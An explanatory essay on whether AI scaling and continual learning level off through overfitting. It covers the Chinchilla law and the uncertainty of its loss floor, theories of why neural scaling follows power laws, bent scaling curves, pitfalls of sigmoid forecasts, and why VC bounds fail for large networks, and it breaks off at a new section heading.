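# Do scaling and learning from new experience saturate through overfitting?

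## Overfitting, generalisation and what it would mean to saturate

A model overfits when it fits the details of its training data so closely that it stops getting better, or gets worse, at predicting data it has not seen. Statisticians have long known of this problem. It matters for AI today because large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, have improved largely through scaling, which means giving them more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), more text and more computing power. Many people expect this to continue, and some also expect models to go on learning from new experience after their release. Either process could saturate, meaning that further training, data or size would bring little or no gain. Many forecasts about AI depend on whether either process must saturate and whether overfitting would be the cause.

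Todd (2026) reviews his own predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. His March 2025 forecast assumed that four drivers of progress would keep working through 2028: pretraining, reinforcement learning, extra computing time while a model answers, and the software that lets a model act as an agent. All four have kept working so far, but his numbers were still too low. Later in 2025 he guessed that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. He thinks a big reason is that nobody could tell in early 2025 whether the faster trend of the previous year would last or fall back, so his forecasts were often halfway between the two.

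People still disagree about whether scaling is hitting limits. In November 2026, *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) said that Stanford's long-running study of AI describes scaling as hitting limits. Later that month, OpenAI's chief scientist released measurements of how well the company's models predict text (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates from these measurements that the models' prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. People disagree partly because "hitting limits" can mean several things, and prediction error is relevant to only some of them.

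### How a language model learns

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters start out random, so its first predictions are worthless. Greene (2026) describes the training process in *Compression and Intelligence*. The model goes through a sequence of text and assigns a probability to each token, given the tokens before it. The training program computes a penalty for how badly the model predicted the real text, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that text more likely. The hope is that the regularities the model learns will also help it with text outside its training data. This long first stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model.

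Post-training follows pretraining. It includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and the training program rewards the attempts that succeed. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits the reinforcement learning stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says that pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. This is a simplification, but a useful one, because it suggests that each stage could run into problems independently of the other.

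The penalty in pretraining is the loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each correct token. Raschka uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "really" after "I", 0.25 to "like" after "I really", and 0.125 to "chocolate" after "I really like". The penalties for the three tokens are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, so the loss is 1.39. If further training raised the probability of "chocolate" to 0.25, the loss would drop to 1.16. Confident mistakes add large penalties, such as 6.9 for a correct token that was given a probability of 0.001. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

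Log-perplexity, the figure OpenAI published, is another name for the same quantity. Greene measures it in bits instead, which makes the three penalties above 1, 2 and 3. Measured this way, it is also the number of bits needed to store the text with the model's help, so a model that predicts better also compresses better. This is why Pachocki can describe pretraining as building a compressor.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss covers only pretraining, which leaves out at least half the picture, and that scores shift with the choice of text and with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If one company reports a loss of 1.4 and another reports 1.3, the difference may therefore not show which model is better. Comparisons work best between models of the same family, measured on the same text.

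### Why held-out data is necessary

The model also must not have trained on that text. A model could in principle reach a very low loss on its training data by storing it word for word, and that loss would not show how it handles a new sentence. So developers keep some data out of training and compute the loss on it. OpenAI used a fixed held-out set from its own codebase for all 13 of the base models it reported. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits this set is small, and a small sample makes the measurement noisier.

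A simple example can illustrate overfitting. Suppose a seedling grows exactly 2 centimetres a week, and a gardener with a bad ruler misreads its height by 1 centimetre every time, alternately too high and too low. The true heights in weeks one to four are 2, 4, 6 and 8 centimetres, but the gardener writes down 3, 3, 7 and 7.

We can fit two models to those four readings. The best straight line misses them by 0.8 centimetres on average. A cubic curve, which has four adjustable coefficients where the line has two, goes through every reading exactly, so its training error is zero. In week five, the seedling is 10 centimetres tall, a reading we didn't use to fit either model. The line predicts 9 centimetres, while the cubic predicts minus 5.

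The cubic fitted the measurement errors as if they were facts about the plant. Its error is zero on the training data and 15 centimetres on the new week. The difference is called the generalisation gap. (For a language model, this is the loss on held-out data minus the loss on training data.) The straight line fits the training data less closely, but its gap is only 0.2 centimetres and it predicts the new week much better, which is what the gardener should care about.

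A model with many coefficients does not necessarily overfit. Very large networks can fit their training data almost perfectly and still predict new data well, an effect related to what researchers call double descent. A large gap between training loss and held-out loss is not proof of harm either. Training loss may fall faster than held-out loss while both fall, and then the model is still getting better at predicting new data.

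Overfitting depends heavily on how often the model sees the same text. One full pass over the training data is an epoch. If the data contains no duplicates, the model predicts each passage in the first epoch before training on it, so its loss is practically a held-out loss and memorising the passage can do little to lower it. Memorisation can lower the loss more from the second epoch onwards, when passages repeat. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, accordingly treats scaling with effectively unlimited data and scaling with limited data as separate subjects. Overfitting in pretraining is mostly a concern when data is limited.

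### Diminishing returns, ceilings and reversals

Someone who says AI progress is saturating could be describing any of three curves. The figures below are invented, and show the held-out loss of three training efforts each time the developer doubles some input, such as data or training time.

| Shape | Start | 1 doubling | 2 doublings | 3 doublings | 4 doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
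| Diminishing returns | 3.00 | 2.70 | 2.43 | 2.19 | 1.97 |
| Ceiling | 3.00 | 2.50 | 2.25 | 2.13 | 2.06 |
| Reversal | 3.00 | 2.60 | 2.45 | 2.55 | 2.80 |

With diminishing returns, each doubling reduces loss by less than the last. In the table, every doubling removes a tenth of the remaining loss. Scaling has normally worked this way from the start. Weng describes the basic finding as a power law, in which loss falls predictably as model size, data and computing power grow. A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes but a flattening curve on ordinary ones, so two people can disagree about whether progress is slowing just because they plot the same results on different axes. The practical worry is the cost of each doubling.

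With a ceiling, by contrast, the gains approach zero. Since lower loss is better, a ceiling on performance appears as a floor under the loss. The loss in the middle row of the table halves its distance to 2.00 with every doubling and will never get below it. Text must have some floor even without overfitting. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the preceding words rarely determine the next word completely, so even a perfect predictor would have some loss.

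A ceiling is also hard to detect early. In the table, the effort that is approaching a ceiling stays ahead of the effort with only diminishing returns for three doublings and falls behind at the fourth. Nobody knows the real floor on loss for the text companies use to measure their models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki's own post lists this unknown floor among the difficulties of using loss as a safety limit.

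The classic sign of overfitting is held-out loss that falls and then rises while training loss keeps falling. Held-out loss that only flattens is ambiguous. If training loss is still falling, overfitting is a likely explanation. If both have flattened, the model may be too small or near the lowest achievable loss, or the training procedure may have stalled.

The three shapes can appear one after another in the same experiment. Lovelace and colleagues write that when a developer trains for many epochs on the same text, each pass helps less than the one before, then hardly at all, and eventually further passes can do harm. They trained hundreds of small models for up to 16 epochs and found that larger models overfit faster on repeated data. They also found that, past a certain amount of repetition, it is better to use the remaining computing power on a bigger model and fewer epochs. So progress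 may still be possible in another direction after extra epochs start to do harm. A reversal is also the easiest of the three shapes to avoid, at least in the narrow sense that a developer can monitor held-out loss, stop when it is lowest and keep that version.

### Training once, and learning afterwards

To scale, a developer usually trains a new, larger model from scratch and compares it with the old one, so the new model doesn't inherit the old one's flaws. Learning from new experience is different because the same parameters have to absorb new material while retaining what the model learned before.

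Researchers call this continual learning, which the essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. The essay notes that most current AI systems lack this ability, and that a model can't recall yesterday's conversation unless it keeps notes. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, finds it odd that the field needs a special term. "All learning is continual," he argues in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He reasons that the world is vastly more complex than any system inside it, so a system has to keep updating its approximations.

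Models can overfit to new experience because it tends to arrive in small amounts, and many passes over a small amount of data typically cause overfitting. Three other problems can also occur, and people often fail to distinguish them. They can arise, for example, when a model that has learned chemistry then trains on law.

The model might have no spare capacity. Its parameters can store only so much information, and if chemistry has used all of that capacity, the model can learn law only by forgetting some chemistry. In that case, a larger model would have helped, but mixing the two subjects from the beginning would not.

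Or the model might forget. It learns law but gets much worse at chemistry, even though a model of the same size trained on both subjects together would have learned both. The cause is then the order of training, not a lack of capacity. The essay on continual learning cites evidence that the model has often lost less than it seems. Traces of the old task tend to survive in the inner layers, and retraining only the output layers can restore much of the old performance. A model that had run out of capacity could not recover with so little retraining.

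The remaining possibility is plasticity loss, where the model has become less able to learn. It may still know chemistry, but it learns law less well than it would have at an earlier stage, given the same texts and amount of training. Here earlier learning harms later learning, whereas in forgetting, later learning harms what was learned earlier.

A model can appear to stop improving because it is full, because it forgets old material as it learns new material, or because it has lost the ability to learn. These problems have very different remedies. The obvious remedy for a full model is to add parameters, while forgetting requires a way to protect or rehearse the old material. Neither would necessarily restore a lost ability to learn.

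The essay argues from everyday practice that forgetting and plasticity loss are not severe. Developers already put language models through very different stages, from pretraining through fine-tuning to reinforcement learning, and these pipelines would not work if either problem were severe. That seems right, but a handful of planned stages is a much milder test than years of daily updates. The essay concludes only that scale and pretraining have substantially reduced both problems. Sutton goes further and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", though he has just co-founded a company to build agents that never stop learning, which gives him a reason to be hopeful.

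A model could avoid all of these failures and still learn slowly. The essay describes this as the weakest point of current models: a mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, while a language model does not reliably get the same benefit from what it already knows. That would limit how much a model gains from each new experience, but it would not mean that the gains must eventually stop.

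Five mechanisms could make scaling or later learning level off. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict loss from model size and data, include a minimum loss that no amount of scaling removes. Overfitting on repeated data becomes a bigger problem as computing power outgrows the supply of good text, which Lovelace and colleagues say is already happening. Limited storage could affect both scaling and later learning, because a model needs capacity to store what it learns. Plasticity loss mainly affects models that keep training for a very long time. Reinforcement learning may also have ceilings, but the loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic have published could not show them because they measure models before that stage.

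## What scaling laws say about flattening

Any forecast of pretraining loss assumes some floor, even if the assumed floor is zero. The usual way of estimating it dates from 2022. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models at the AI lab DeepMind, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, to learn how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a bigger model and more text. They concluded that the two should grow at the same rate. They then used this result to train a model named Chinchilla, and their formula became known as the Chinchilla law:

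L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

### The three terms

L is the final loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. It should equal the entropy of the text, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's finite size, since even a perfectly trained model with N parameters predicts worse than the ideal predictor. B/D^β is the loss added by finite training. The model is trained on only D tokens for a limited number of steps, so it ends up worse than the best possible model of its size.

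The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The exponents α and β determine how quickly the returns diminish. Using ten times as many parameters divides the size penalty by 10^0.34, or about 2.2, and using ten times as much text divides the data penalty by 10^0.28, or about 1.9.

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size penalty is 406.4 divided by 70 billion to the power 0.34, which is 0.083, and its data penalty, calculated the same way, is 0.163. The law therefore predicts a loss of 1.94, about 0.25 above the floor. With ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, the penalties fall to 0.038 and 0.086, and the predicted loss is 1.81, about 0.12 above the floor. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so halving the part of the loss that scaling can remove takes about 100 times the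 compute, and halving it again would take another 100 times.

The total loss fell by only 6%. The model typically gave the correct token a 14% chance before and a 16% chance after, and would give it an 18% chance at the floor.

Growing only the model reduces the loss much less. With ten times the parameters and the same 1.4 trillion tokens, the loss would be 1.89, and even an infinitely large model would only reach 1.85. A developer who kept adding parameters would see the curve flatten and might think the loss had reached its floor, but training on more text would lower it further. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter version of the law, in which only the larger of the two penalties counts. Under that version, growing one resource far beyond the other brings no benefit.

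### Why the law contains no overfitting

Both penalties can only shrink as N and D grow, so in this formula a bigger model or more data never raises the loss. The formula therefore cannot describe overfitting like that of the cubic curve, which predicted a seedling at minus 5 centimetres.

Hoffmann and colleagues derived the data penalty by assuming that the model sees each token once. Training loss in a first epoch is practically the same as held-out loss, so they fitted the law to smoothed training loss, which could not have shown a generalisation gap. Chinchilla's training did repeat some text. It went over its main web dataset 1.24 times and over Wikipedia, about 1% of the mix, 3.4 times. That is very little repetition, and later researchers have written separate laws for heavy repetition.

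Under the Chinchilla law, returns to scale diminish and performance approaches a ceiling but never gets worse. If a model's loss flattens in the way this law describes, overfitting isn't the reason.

### Why the floor is hard to measure

No model in the experiments came near a loss of 1.69. The colour scale in the chart of their results runs from 2 to 5, so the floor of 1.69 is an extrapolation beyond the data. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the colours of the dots in that chart, fitted the same formula to them, and got a different estimate of the floor.

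| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Floor E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.0 and 0.35 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2,085.4 and 0.37 |
| Loss at 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Loss at 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Loss at 7 trillion parameters, 140 trillion tokens | 1.75 | 1.85 |

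The two versions predict nearly the same loss for Chinchilla. But the original constants predict a loss of 1.81 for the 700-billion-parameter model, while under the new constants no model of any size can get below 1.82. The correction to the minimum loss is about as large as the total improvement the law predicts from 100 times the compute.

The original constants fit poorly because the program that fitted them averaged the errors instead of summing them, which made it stop too early. The original team has confirmed this. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the fit even worse. The new floor has a standard error of 0.03, but that figure assumes the formula has the right shape.

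The floor, meaning the loss that scaling cannot remove, may be close to zero for computer code. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two laws to the same models trained on code. The Chinchilla law gave a substantial floor, while a rival called Farseer gave one close to zero. The paper makes a reasonable case for the lower figure, which is that a long enough stretch of code is very often followed by only one token wherever it appears. That argument also shows that the floor depends on how much context the model gets. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* splits the floor into a part that extra context can lower and a part that nothing can lower.

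The floor is also specific to one dataset and one tokenizer. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer tokens leaves more uncertainty in each one, which raises the loss per token, including the floor. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) had to fit new constants to use the law on C4, a public collection of web text, because the published constants described DeepMind's own web data.

A more recent estimate has the same difficulty. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from publicly released models to a floor of 0.593 bits per byte, a unit that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. The best model it measured, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base, scored 0.638. The paper then repeats its calculations with the floor set anywhere between those two values. Depending on which value is used, Kimi's loss could still fall by as much as 7% or not at all.

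Flattening is hard to detect partly because a power law approaching a floor looks like a straight line on logarithmic axes until late. In an invented example, the floor is 0.1, and the part of the loss above it starts at 8 and halves with each tenfold increase in compute. The measured losses would be 8.1, 4.1, 2.1, 1.1, 0.6, 0.35 and 0.23. Over the first three steps, each loss is 51% or 52% of the one before, so the loss seems to be heading to zero. The ratios reach 58% and 64% only at the fifth and sixth steps, and the sixth step takes a million times the original compute.

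To measure how much this matters, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, wrote an algorithm that searches for every set of constants that fits the data almost equally well. The usual method returns only one. On synthetic data, they found two fits within 1% of the best possible one that, at 300 times the largest training run, differed by a factor of 75 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. On four real sets of training runs, the curves that fitted at least as well as the usual method's answer differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of the spread on real data comes from the usual method missing the best fit, so better fitting would narrow it, but the synthetic case shows that some would remain.

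The Chinchilla law still works well for dividing a compute budget between model size and training data, which is what it was designed to do. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla used, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice holds up when the analysis is perturbed in various ways. The law is less reliable for predicting the loss of much larger models. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that it describes its own data well but predicts held-out runs less accurately the further they are from the compute range of the fit. The floor is the least trustworthy number in the formula because it requires the furthest extrapolation.

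An uncertain floor makes the exponents uncertain too. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a scaling law with an exponent of only 0.076 for model size, far below Chinchilla's 0.34. Much of the difference may come from whether the fit includes a floor. With unlimited data, the Chinchilla law gives a loss of 2.46 at 100 million parameters and 2.04 at 1 billion. A power law with no floor that passes through those two points has an exponent of 0.081, close to Kaplan's 0.076.

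### Two explanations of the power law

Whether the curve will keep its shape depends on why it has that shape, and there are two main explanations.

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) gives a geometric explanation of scaling laws. It treats each input as a point in a space. Real inputs fill only a thin region of that space, the data manifold, which has d dimensions. A model with N parameters can divide this region into roughly N cells and fit a linear function inside each. If the cells have sides of length s, N is proportional to 1/s^d. The error inside a cell grows as s², and the loss depends on the square of the error, so the loss grows as s⁴. The loss above the floor is therefore proportional to 1/N^(4/d).

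With two dimensions, halving the side of every cell takes 4 times the parameters and cuts the loss above the floor by a factor of 16. With 50 dimensions, the same improvement takes 2^50 times the parameters, about a quadrillion. When data has many dimensions, the loss therefore falls more slowly as networks grow, but it also keeps falling up to larger sizes. Sharma and Kaplan predict that the largest network size at which the power law still holds grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

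"A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold" tested the formula that the scaling exponent is about 4/d, where d is the number of dimensions in the data. In small networks trained to imitate other, randomly generated networks, where d can be set directly, the formula matched closely. The match is much looser for language models. An exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, but the paper measured at least 90. The theory allows this because 4/d is only a lower limit on the exponent, but that also makes the theory harder to refute. Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34 would imply about 12 dimensions.

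In the theory, the power law can end in several ways. If the dataset is finite, the model eventually overfits it. If the data contains noise, the loss levels off at the floor. Sharma and Kaplan also raise the possibility that the manifold is shaped like a pancake, with extra dimensions so thin that only very large models can resolve them. Once a model has resolved the wide dimensions, it would have to resolve the thin ones to improve further, and the curve would become shallower while still far above its floor.

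*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the geometric account to cover data as well as parameters. When one resource is practically unlimited and the other is scarce, adding more of the scarce one divides the manifold more finely. This is called resolution-limited scaling, and its exponent is usually below 1 and depends on the data. Adding more of the plentiful resource instead brings the loss closer to a limit, and the remaining gap shrinks in inverse proportion to dataset size or network width. This is called variance-limited scaling, because the gap comes from random variation around the limiting model. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) adds that both kinds occur at the same time, with a resolution-limited exponent for the bottleneck and variance-limited exponents for everything else.

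This predicts that a developer who adds only the plentiful resource will get quick gains and then almost none. The scarce resource sets this plateau, which moves when that resource grows, though it is easy to mistake for a fixed limit.

The other explanation, from *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023), is based on skills instead of geometry. In this explanation, a model learns indivisible pieces, called quanta, such as a fact or a way of doing arithmetic. Some are useful far more often than others, and a well-trained model learns the most useful ones first. Suppose the k-th most useful piece matters for a fraction of text proportional to 1/k^(α+1), and that learning it lowers the loss on that text from b to a. Then a model that has learned the first n pieces still has loss b on text that needs a piece it lacks. Averaging over all text gives a loss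 of a plus a term proportional to 1/n^α, which is a power law with a floor at a. If every piece takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size N, so the loss follows the same power law in N.

Michaud and colleagues showed that this can happen by building an artificial task out of 500 separate puzzles, some much more common in the data than others. Small networks learned each puzzle abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss declined smoothly. The pattern was less clear in Pythia, a family of open language models. The loss on most individual tokens improved at several model sizes, which suggests that predicting a typical token takes several skills. The first six models followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, but the seventh and largest was off the line, and the researchers left it out of the fit. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds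 that the account predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

On this view, scaling keeps improving models as long as there are rarer skills to learn. Each rarer skill reduces the average loss less because it comes up less often, though it may matter a lot to the people who need it. The gains would end early only if there were no more skills to learn, or if the rare skills were much rarer than a power law implies. Hardly anyone can check this in advance, because no model has learned those skills yet.

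### Newer theories

Recent work mostly refines these two ideas. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) generalises the skills-based account by tracing the power law to a long tail of increasingly rare patterns in the data and treating scaling as pushing a frontier further into that tail. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) derives the exponent for data from two measurable properties of text, one of which is how quickly uncertainty about the next token shrinks as the model sees more of the preceding text. If this works, researchers could estimate how steep the curve should be before they train a large model, but they would still need to find its floor.

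*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) offers a different reason why bigger models are better. A model represents each word or concept as a direction in an internal space. It has to fit more than fifty thousand tokens, and many more concepts, into a space with at most a few thousand dimensions, so the directions overlap and interfere with one another. This crowding is called superposition. When many directions share a space with m dimensions, the geometry makes their squared overlap about 1/m, so doubling the model's width (the number of dimensions) halves the interference.

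They tested this in a small artificial model, using weight decay (which shrinks a model's weights slightly at every training step) to control the amount of crowding. With little crowding, the loss followed a power law only if the concepts' frequencies did. With heavy crowding, the loss fell in proportion to 1/m for a wide range of frequencies. Four families of open language models were heavily crowded and fitted this prediction. The Chinchilla exponent of 0.34 fits reasonably well too. Among the models Hoffmann and colleagues trained, one with 16 billion parameters is 8 times as wide as one with 74 million, and has about 219 times as many parameters. At that rate, an exponent of 1 for width corresponds to about 0.39 for parameters.

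This theory also has an end point, because the interference vanishes when the model has as many dimensions as things to represent. Until then, the size penalty keeps shrinking, and overfitting plays no part in it.

Overfitting does play a part in the last of these theories. Training methods tend to favour certain solutions even when nobody specifies them, a tendency known as implicit bias. D'Amico, Bocchi and Negri (2026), in *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves*, studied how this bias shapes the whole course of training, not just its end. They measured progress by the overall size of the weights, which grows during training. At first, the error on new examples fell along the same power law whatever the amount of data. Each curve then left the power law at an elbow and either flattened or showed overfitting. With more data, the elbow came later and the error reached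 a lower minimum. They derived this for a single-layer network and found the same pattern in several types of image classifier.

Here every training run saturates or overfits, but the best result keeps improving as the dataset grows, so overfitting within a run isn't evidence that scaling as a whole is ending. These results come from image classifiers trained on the same pictures many times, whereas a language model makes a single pass through its text in ordinary pretraining, so the elbow may not appear there.

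### Laws with bends in them

All these accounts treat the power law as the normal case, but real curves sometimes change slope. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight bend in their data, so projections from the smallest models differed from those from the largest. They left the bend for future work.

Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula for such curves in 2023, the broken neural scaling law. On logarithmic axes it consists of straight segments joined by smooth bends. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, restate it and extend it. With one bend, it is:

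y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x^(c₁)/d)^|1/f|)^(−f)

Here y is the loss or error, x is whatever the developer is scaling, and a is the floor. Before the bend, the part of y above the floor falls with exponent c₀. The bend comes where x^(c₁) equals d. After it, the exponent is c₀ + c₁ if f is positive and c₀ − c₁ if f is negative. The closer f is to zero, the sharper the bend. If f is negative and c₁ is larger than c₀, the curve rises after the bend, so the same formula can describe improvement that speeds up, improvement that slows down, and performance that gets worse.

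The unified version lets parameters, data, training steps and other settings all vary at once. It also has a term for overfitting, which matters when the model trains for more than one epoch. In its simplest form, this version adds a rising power law to a falling one, b·x^(−c) + g·x^h. The falling part dominates early and the rising part late, so the loss is lowest in between. Caballero and colleagues tested every fit on held-out points and report that the unified law extrapolates considerably more accurately than the Chinchilla formula and other alternatives. In one example, they use it to predict results at scales ten times larger in several dimensions at once.

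A tenfold extrapolation helps a developer plan the next model, but it falls far short of predicting where scaling ends. The formula can describe a bend once the data contains signs of it, and those signs appear much earlier when the bend is gradual. Suppose c₁ is 0.2 and the curve is about to become shallower. At a hundredth of the scale where the bend occurs, a sharp bend (f = −0.2) changes the part of the curve above the floor by only 0.2%, which measurement noise would easily hide. A gradual bend (f = −1) already changes it by 40% at the same point.

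### Can anyone forecast the bend?

People have argued about flattening mostly in terms of a different curve, the sigmoid or S-curve, which grows faster and faster until an inflection point, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. The Chinchilla law isn't a sigmoid, since its gains shrink from the start. But measures of AI capabilities over time have often looked exponential, and a common reply is that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid.

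*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why early data is little help in locating a sigmoid's ceiling. In the most common sigmoid, the logistic curve, the growth rate is a constant multiplied by the current level and by one minus the fraction of the ceiling already reached. While the level is low, that last factor is close to 1 and the curve is almost exponential. At a level of 1, a ceiling of 100 slows growth by 1% and a ceiling of 1,000 slows it by 0.1%, so telling the two ceilings apart requires measurements precise enough to detect that difference. Some other S-shaped curves are exactly exponential until they reach half their ceiling, and for those even perfect early data doesn't show where the ceiling is.

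The resulting forecasts tend to predict flattening too early. Sandberg and colleagues found that fitted sigmoids usually put the inflection point close to the present. In their simulated epidemic, the estimated inflection point moved later as the forecast date did, until the real one arrived. For decades, forecasters have predicted that world oil production would soon peak. A peer-reviewed forecast from July 2020 estimated that COVID-19 infections would eventually total 14 million, but the real number had passed ten times that by the following year.

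The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. METR had reported that time horizons had grown exponentially since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, published in February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a sigmoid to the 15 leading models in METR's data and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before publication. The sigmoid fitted much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340.

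That comparison is weaker than it looks, as they partly acknowledge. The sigmoid has an extra adjustable constant, and they measured the fit on the same 15 points they had used to make it. They also minimised errors in the time horizon itself, while METR had fitted its logarithm, so the few newest models, which have by far the longest horizons, largely determine the result. Given Sandberg and colleagues' findings, we would also expect the fit to show an inflection point just before the present whether or not growth was slowing.

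The trend did not flatten when predicted. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which is critical of METR's chart, reproduces it up to its last update in May 2026 and still finds exponential growth. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, ranks the Wharton team first in a mock hall of fame for misidentified sigmoids, ahead of forecasts that solar power was about to level off and United Nations projections that falling birth rates were about to stabilise. That is a little unfair, because Ge and colleagues wrote that continued exponential growth was plausible and that they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to make one.

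They also had a better argument than the curve fit. They model AI capability as a product of separate technologies, such as pretrained models and reasoning, each of which follows its own S-curve. They prove that a product of staggered S-curves grows roughly exponentially until the last one passes its inflection point, then levels off. So the long trend can be real even if it depends on someone inventing the next technology in time. Astral Codex Ten describes the airspeed record similarly. Jets replaced propellers, then ramjets replaced jets, and the record stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour when nobody paid for a successor.

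The essay proposes that forecasters model whatever is driving a trend if they can, and otherwise assume that it will last about as long as it already has. If the scaling era began in 2019, that gives roughly another seven years, with a 22% chance of less than two. This is a sensible default, and better than assuming that the trend is always about to bend. But it treats what drives progress as unknown, and we do know something about pretraining loss. Halving the loss above the floor takes about 100 times the compute, unless training becomes more efficient. A trend over calendar time therefore also depends on budgets and new methods, and it could bend because money ran short even if the scaling law still held.

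## Why very large models can fit their training data and still generalise

According to the Chinchilla law, a bigger model trained on the same amount of data never has a higher loss. This conflicts with what statistics textbooks long taught, that a model with too many parameters for its data will overfit. If language models behaved that way, making them bigger would eventually make them worse. The textbook view explains the seedling example well, but it is a poor guide to large neural networks.

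### The classical case for saturation

Explanations usually start with the bias-variance trade-off. Suppose many gardeners measure identical seedlings once a week for four weeks, with random errors of about 1 centimetre. Each gardener fits a curve to their four readings and uses it to predict the height in week five, when the true height is 10 centimetres. The bias is the difference between their average prediction and the true height. The variance measures how much the individual predictions scatter around that average. The expected squared error is the bias squared plus the variance.

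| Model | Coefficients | Bias (cm) | Typical scatter (cm) | Expected squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant height | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 25.3 |
| Straight line | 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 0 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| Cubic | 4 | 0 | 8.3 | 69 |

A constant is too rigid to follow the growth. The other three have no bias, but every extra coefficient gives the measurement errors more influence, so the model's error falls and then rises in a U shape. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes a standard textbook's warning that a model that fits its training data perfectly has overfitted and will usually do badly on new data.

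Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis turned a similar intuition into a guarantee. Their measure of capacity, the VC dimension, is the largest number of points for which a model can produce every possible assignment of two labels. A straight line on a plane can split three suitably placed points in all eight ways but can't split any four points in all sixteen, so its VC dimension is 3. For a model with VC dimension d and n independent training examples, this holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

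error on new data − training error ≤ √[(d·(ln(2n/d) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / n]

For the straight line, with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 5.8 percentage points, which is useful to know.

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) proved that a two-layer network with 2n + m parameters can reproduce any labels on any n points with m input values each. With a billion parameters and a thousand inputs, such a network can do this for almost 500 million points, so its VC dimension d is at least about 500 million. For d = 500 million and a billion training examples, the right-hand side of the bound is 1.09. The bound then guarantees only that the error rate on new data is at most 109 percentage points above the training error, which is uninformative because no error rate exceeds 100%. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 5 points would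 take about 2 trillion examples.

VC bounds also get weaker as networks get deeper. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) shows that, for a common type of network, the VC dimension grows roughly as the number of parameters times the number of layers, times a logarithmic factor. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that VC bounds and many related ones are often vacuous for language models, meaning that they allow any result.

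The VC bound has to cover the worst function the network could represent, even if training never finds it, so a vacuous bound is not evidence that a model overfits.

### Networks that fit random labels

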